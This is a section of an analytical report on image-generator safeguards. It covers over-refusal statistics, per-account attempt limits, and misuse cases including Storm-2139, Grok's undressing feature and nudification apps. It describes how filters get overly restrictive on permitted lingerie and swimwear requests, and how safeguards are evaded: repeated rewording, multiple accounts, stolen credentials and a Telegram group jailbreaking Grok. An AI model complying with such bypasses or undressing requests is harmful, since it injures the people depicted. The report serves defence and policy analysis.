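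These models are now old, and refusal rates in everyday use are surely much lower. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, so the test concentrates on difficult cases. The harmful prompts were direct requests, not attacks.

Across all systems and categories, safer systems refused more permitted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean that the safety and refusal rankings were identical). OpenAI's test of GPT-4o showed the same trade-off within one system. But the size of the trade-off varies. On sexual content, DALL·E 3 through the API was practically as safe as Imagen 3 and refused half as many permitted prompts. Cheng and colleagues attribute DALL·E 3's generally mild over-refusal to its language-model text filter. Google may also prohibit more than OpenAI, in which case some of Imagen's refusals were correct under Google's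 rules.

FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both relied on a check of the finished picture, but they are at opposite ends of the table for violence. A filter's position in the stack evidently matters less than what it can recognise and where its threshold is set.

When a language model rewrote the permitted sexual-content prompts in more neutral terms, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 7% of them instead of 36.5%, and Imagen 3 refused 50.5% instead of 68%. A third of the rewritten prompts had a different meaning from the original, so the accepted prompts often didn't match what the user had asked for.

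In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user from the lingerie trade complains that the service blocks ordinary catalogue pictures of lingerie and swimwear. A swimwear designer says it even rejected a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Others say they have gone back to expensive photo shoots or recommend a competitor with looser rules. People with no complaint have little reason to post there, so the thread can't be used to estimate how common these refusals are.

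### Limits on repeated attempts

All the defences so far check one request at a time, and even a small failure rate adds up over many requests. By the formula for repeated tries given earlier, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. A service can reduce this figure by improving its filter or allowing fewer tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries |
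|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |

Stopping an attacker after 10 tries instead of 100 gives almost the same protection as a filter that fails a tenth as often, and may be much easier to achieve. White Circle needed about 138 calls for each successful prompt on GPT-Image-2. If every call were equally likely to succeed, an attacker stopped after 10 would have had a 7% chance of success. The real chance is probably lower, because early calls in a search have little feedback to build on and succeed less often.

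To enforce such a limit without restricting everyone, a service has to recognise when someone is searching for a prompt that gets past its filters. The stateful defence described earlier could count how many similar prompts an account sends and how many of them the filters block. If the counts get too high, the service can slow the account down, alert a human reviewer or suspend access. This adds hardly any delay and doesn't change the images, but the provider has to keep records of what its customers ask for.

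Near-identical attempts are the easiest to detect and may be the least dangerous. Suppose one wording in ten has a 10% chance of working on each try, and the rest never work. A try with a random wording then has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has a 10% chance of succeeding, because the wording has to be one of the good ones, while an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance. A monitor that only looks for similar wordings would therefore miss the more dangerous search.

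Over-refusal makes attackers harder to tell from ordinary customers. The invented search for dog pictures had 31 rejections in 40 queries. A swimwear seller whose permitted requests were rejected as often as the sexual-content prompts were on Imagen 3 would have about 27 in 40, and would probably keep rewording them as a search program does. A monitor that counts rejections would suspend this customer soon after the attacker. If the filter wrongly blocked only 1% of permitted requests, the seller would average fewer than one rejection in 40, and the attacker would stand out.

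Attackers can also get around a per-account limit by using several accounts, unless the service can link them through a payment card, a phone number or the similarity of the requests. Ten unlinked accounts with ten tries each bring the chance of success back to 63%. Each extra account takes some effort or money, so the limit makes a search harder or more expensive even where it can't prevent one.

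## Misuse observed outside research

People can make fake sexual pictures of real people without defeating a hosted generator's safeguards. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that help people make such pictures, lists ordinary photo editors, commercial models on the web and open models that run on a home computer as tools for doing so. Investigators have also found more than 100 "nudification" apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. These apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

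Many real cases therefore involve no prompt attack. Even on well-known hosted services, people sometimes got the picture they wanted simply by asking for it.

### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, AI-generated pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely online. The news site 404 Media linked them to Microsoft Designer, a hosted image generator. If the link is right, users probably defeated a safeguard, since Microsoft's terms prohibit such pictures. But a filter can also fail without an attack if it doesn't recognise an ordinary request as sexual. Only the prompts or Microsoft's records could show whether there was an attack.

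Cases that reach the news are also an unusual sample. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined AI nudification on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and found that 56% of the people targeted were not celebrities; in videos, the share was 60%. Earlier studies overlooked these victims because each appears in only a few pictures, which circulate less and attract little public attention. News reports may over-represent famous AI services for a similar reason.

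### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a Virginia federal court against members of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services and altered what those services could do. It then resold access, with instructions for making prohibited pictures, including intimate images of celebrities.

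Microsoft says that six people built the tools and that another ten used them to make images. It says the tools worked on other companies' platforms as well as its own Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The law firm Akin Gump adds in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* that the complaint mentions DALL·E.

Of the incidents described here, this one has the clearest evidence that people deliberately defeated a hosted generator's safeguards. That evidence consists of Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit, and Microsoft has an interest in showing that its safeguards took effort to bypass. Microsoft kept the prompts and pictures out of its filings to stop them from spreading further, so outsiders can't tell how much the bypass depended on the wording of the prompts.

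The scheme involved much more than a black-box prompt attack. Someone using stolen credentials looks like a legitimate customer, so suspending the account first hurts the person whose credentials were stolen. Limits on attempts per account also protect less against such a group.

In the alleged division of labour, a few people with technical skills find a way around the safeguards and sell it to many people without those skills. The difficulty of developing a bypass therefore does not limit how many people can use it.

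### Grok's image editor

On December 29, 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Users could have Grok remove clothes, put people in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14.

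Most users needed no trick to get these pictures, so the safeguards in this case were permissive or missing. The first restriction changed who could make such requests but not what they could request. X could presumably have introduced the second restriction from the start.

Some people also looked for ways around Grok's limits. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites two reports by Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media. One, from May 2025, describes how Grok would "remove her clothes" on X, months before the new feature. The other, from 2026, describes a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok (got it to ignore its restrictions).

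#### How many pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to all 4.6 million that Grok made in that time. The sampling error is only about 30,000 images in either direction.

The group's definition of sexualised matters much more. According to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), it included people in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so the 3 million figure isn't a count of nudes. Many services would allow some of these pictures. The group also didn't analyse the prompts or original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether a picture was an edit, whether the original was already sexualised or whether the person had consented.

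The New York Times made a separate, deliberately cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, close to the group's figure of almost 2 million. This second estimate helps because the group's legal dispute with Musk might lead readers to suspect it of choosing a high figure. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and an appeal was pending after the court dismissed the case.

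An automated prompt search would reach such numbers very slowly. White Circle needed about 138 calls for each successful prompt on GPT-Image-2, so finding 3 million of them would take over 400 million calls. An attacker could reuse the prompts that worked but would still have to find them first, while Grok's users could start with a plain request.

### Tools with nothing to bypass

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found the same weakness in smaller tools when it tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Seven complied with a direct request to make a person topless, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. The researchers used the same plain wording each time and didn't try to get around any safeguard. Lead researcher Paul Bouchaud told Wired that developers could choose whether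 to add protections and that many had not.

AI Forensics also set up image editors that recorded requests but produced no pictures. In seven days, the editors received more than 1,000 prompts with uploaded images. About 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress someone.

These are percentages of requests, not people, and a few users could have sent many of the requests. The requests also came from visitors to a site known for open models, who may differ from ChatGPT users. Still, someone who can get a fake nude with one plain sentence has little reason to search for a stealthy prompt elsewhere. A better filter on ChatGPT would then reduce misuse there, but some of it could move to another tool.

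### What official counts can't identify

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, found more AI-generated images of such abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images in those six months, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole previous year, which means the monthly average nearly tripled.

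These figures cover only still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 for 2025, which includes videos. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a legal update, reports 3,443 videos that year, an increase of 26,385% on 2024. The percentage is so large because there were only 13 videos in 2024.

The analysts who compile these figures judge whether a finished image is illegal, without seeing the prompt or any refusals that came before it. They would count an image the same way whether it came from a hosted generator whose filter was defeated, a hosted generator with no suitable filter, or an open model run at home. The total could rise because one person made a large set or because analysts searched more places, without any change in how well hosted safeguards work.

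Other official figures have the same limitation:

- In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these may include images altered with ordinary editing software.
- The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 182,000 reports involving AI-generated content in 2025, according to Google. Google's own classifiers tag such material in the reports it sends, but they do so regardless of where it came from.

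### What people admit to

Surveys can cover pictures that never appear in public. In July 2026, Google released a study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. According to Infobae (2026), the study found that people share much of the non-consensual sexual content they make with AI through direct messages or keep it in private cloud storage, where others are unlikely to detect it. Among those who admitted making AI nudes, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology.

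The study may draw on a survey by Rebecca Umbach of Google and her colleagues, which covered 7,231 adults in the same three countries. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% of respondents said they had created, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of someone without consent. The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. The unweighted average of these rates is 4.1%, so the US probably counts for more in the overall figure because of its larger population.

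With about 2,400 respondents per country, these rates correspond to fewer than 300 people in all. Among those who created such images, 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12% said they did it for money. These percentages are rough because so few people are involved, and people may hide what they did or misreport why.

The questions Hedrih describes concern what people did, to whom and why, so someone who used a nudification app could give the same answers as someone who repeatedly reworded requests to ChatGPT. The survey deliberately covered a range of tools, from simple apps to custom-built models, so its 3.2% figure is not a rate of attacks on hosted generators.

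The motives give some indirect evidence about safeguards. People who are only curious or joking may give up after a refusal, even if a determined attacker could get past the filter. According to Infobae, the Google study concluded that mandatory safety measures could deter some of this abuse. People who want money or revenge are more likely to keep trying or to switch tools. A survey could test this by asking people whether a service had refused their request and what they did next.

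### The EU ban

In the EU, a hosted service can now break the law by having poor safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned selling, putting into service or using AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

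The ban covers apps designed for undressing people and, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), services without sufficient protections against this misuse. A general image generator as permissive as Grok was in early January could therefore fall under it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising Politico, attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok.

The rule's requirements are less clear for a service whose filters sometimes fail under attack. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. Regulators could set a maximum success rate for attacks, but they would have to specify which attack to test, who or what judges the results, and how to count successes.

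According to Entrevue, the ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people and material involving children, but not legal nudity. An attacker who uses a stealthy prompt to produce a nude picture of an invented adult, or a gory battle scene, has evaded the provider's rules, but this ban doesn't prohibit the picture.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The Commission sent its first requests for information, which concerned nudification apps, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta.

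### Removal under US law

The US Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove qualifying images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*. The person pictured doesn't need to show which tool produced the image or whether anyone bypassed a filter, which would usually be impossible to prove.

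This duty to remove images doesn't require companies to block requests to their generators. It also helps only people who know that a picture exists, so it offers little protection against the private sharing and storage that the Google study describes. A company that runs both a generator and a social network, as Musk's does, may have to remove a picture from the network even if it was allowed to generate it.

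In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove 13 apps from their stores.

### Who may test for illegal imagery

The experiments described so far involve sexual images of adults, violence or harmless substitutes. Researchers cannot simply repeat them for child sexual abuse material, because a successful attack would create an illegal image. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing such material, explains how US law limits testing.

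Developers and providers must report the material when they find it. They can use hashes, which are digital fingerprints, to recognise known images, and in certain cases they may train detectors on numerical representations of material found on their own platforms. But they can't directly assess whether a generative model can produce it. Law enforcement agencies have the authority to do this but may lack the money or technical expertise.

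Success rates for adult nudity are a poor guide to how often attacks produce sexual images of children. A service may use separate filters and stricter thresholds for images of children, so attacks could succeed much less often, but outsiders have no lawful way to measure this. The official counts can't be used to work out a service's rate either, because they don't identify the generator.

UK law also makes it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce such material or to distribute a model adapted for it. In November 2025, however, the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations test models under controlled conditions. According to Watson, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wants developers to test new models thoroughly before release. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the foundation offers to help with independent audits before and after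 launch. Developers in the United States would need legal permission before running the tests the foundation wants.
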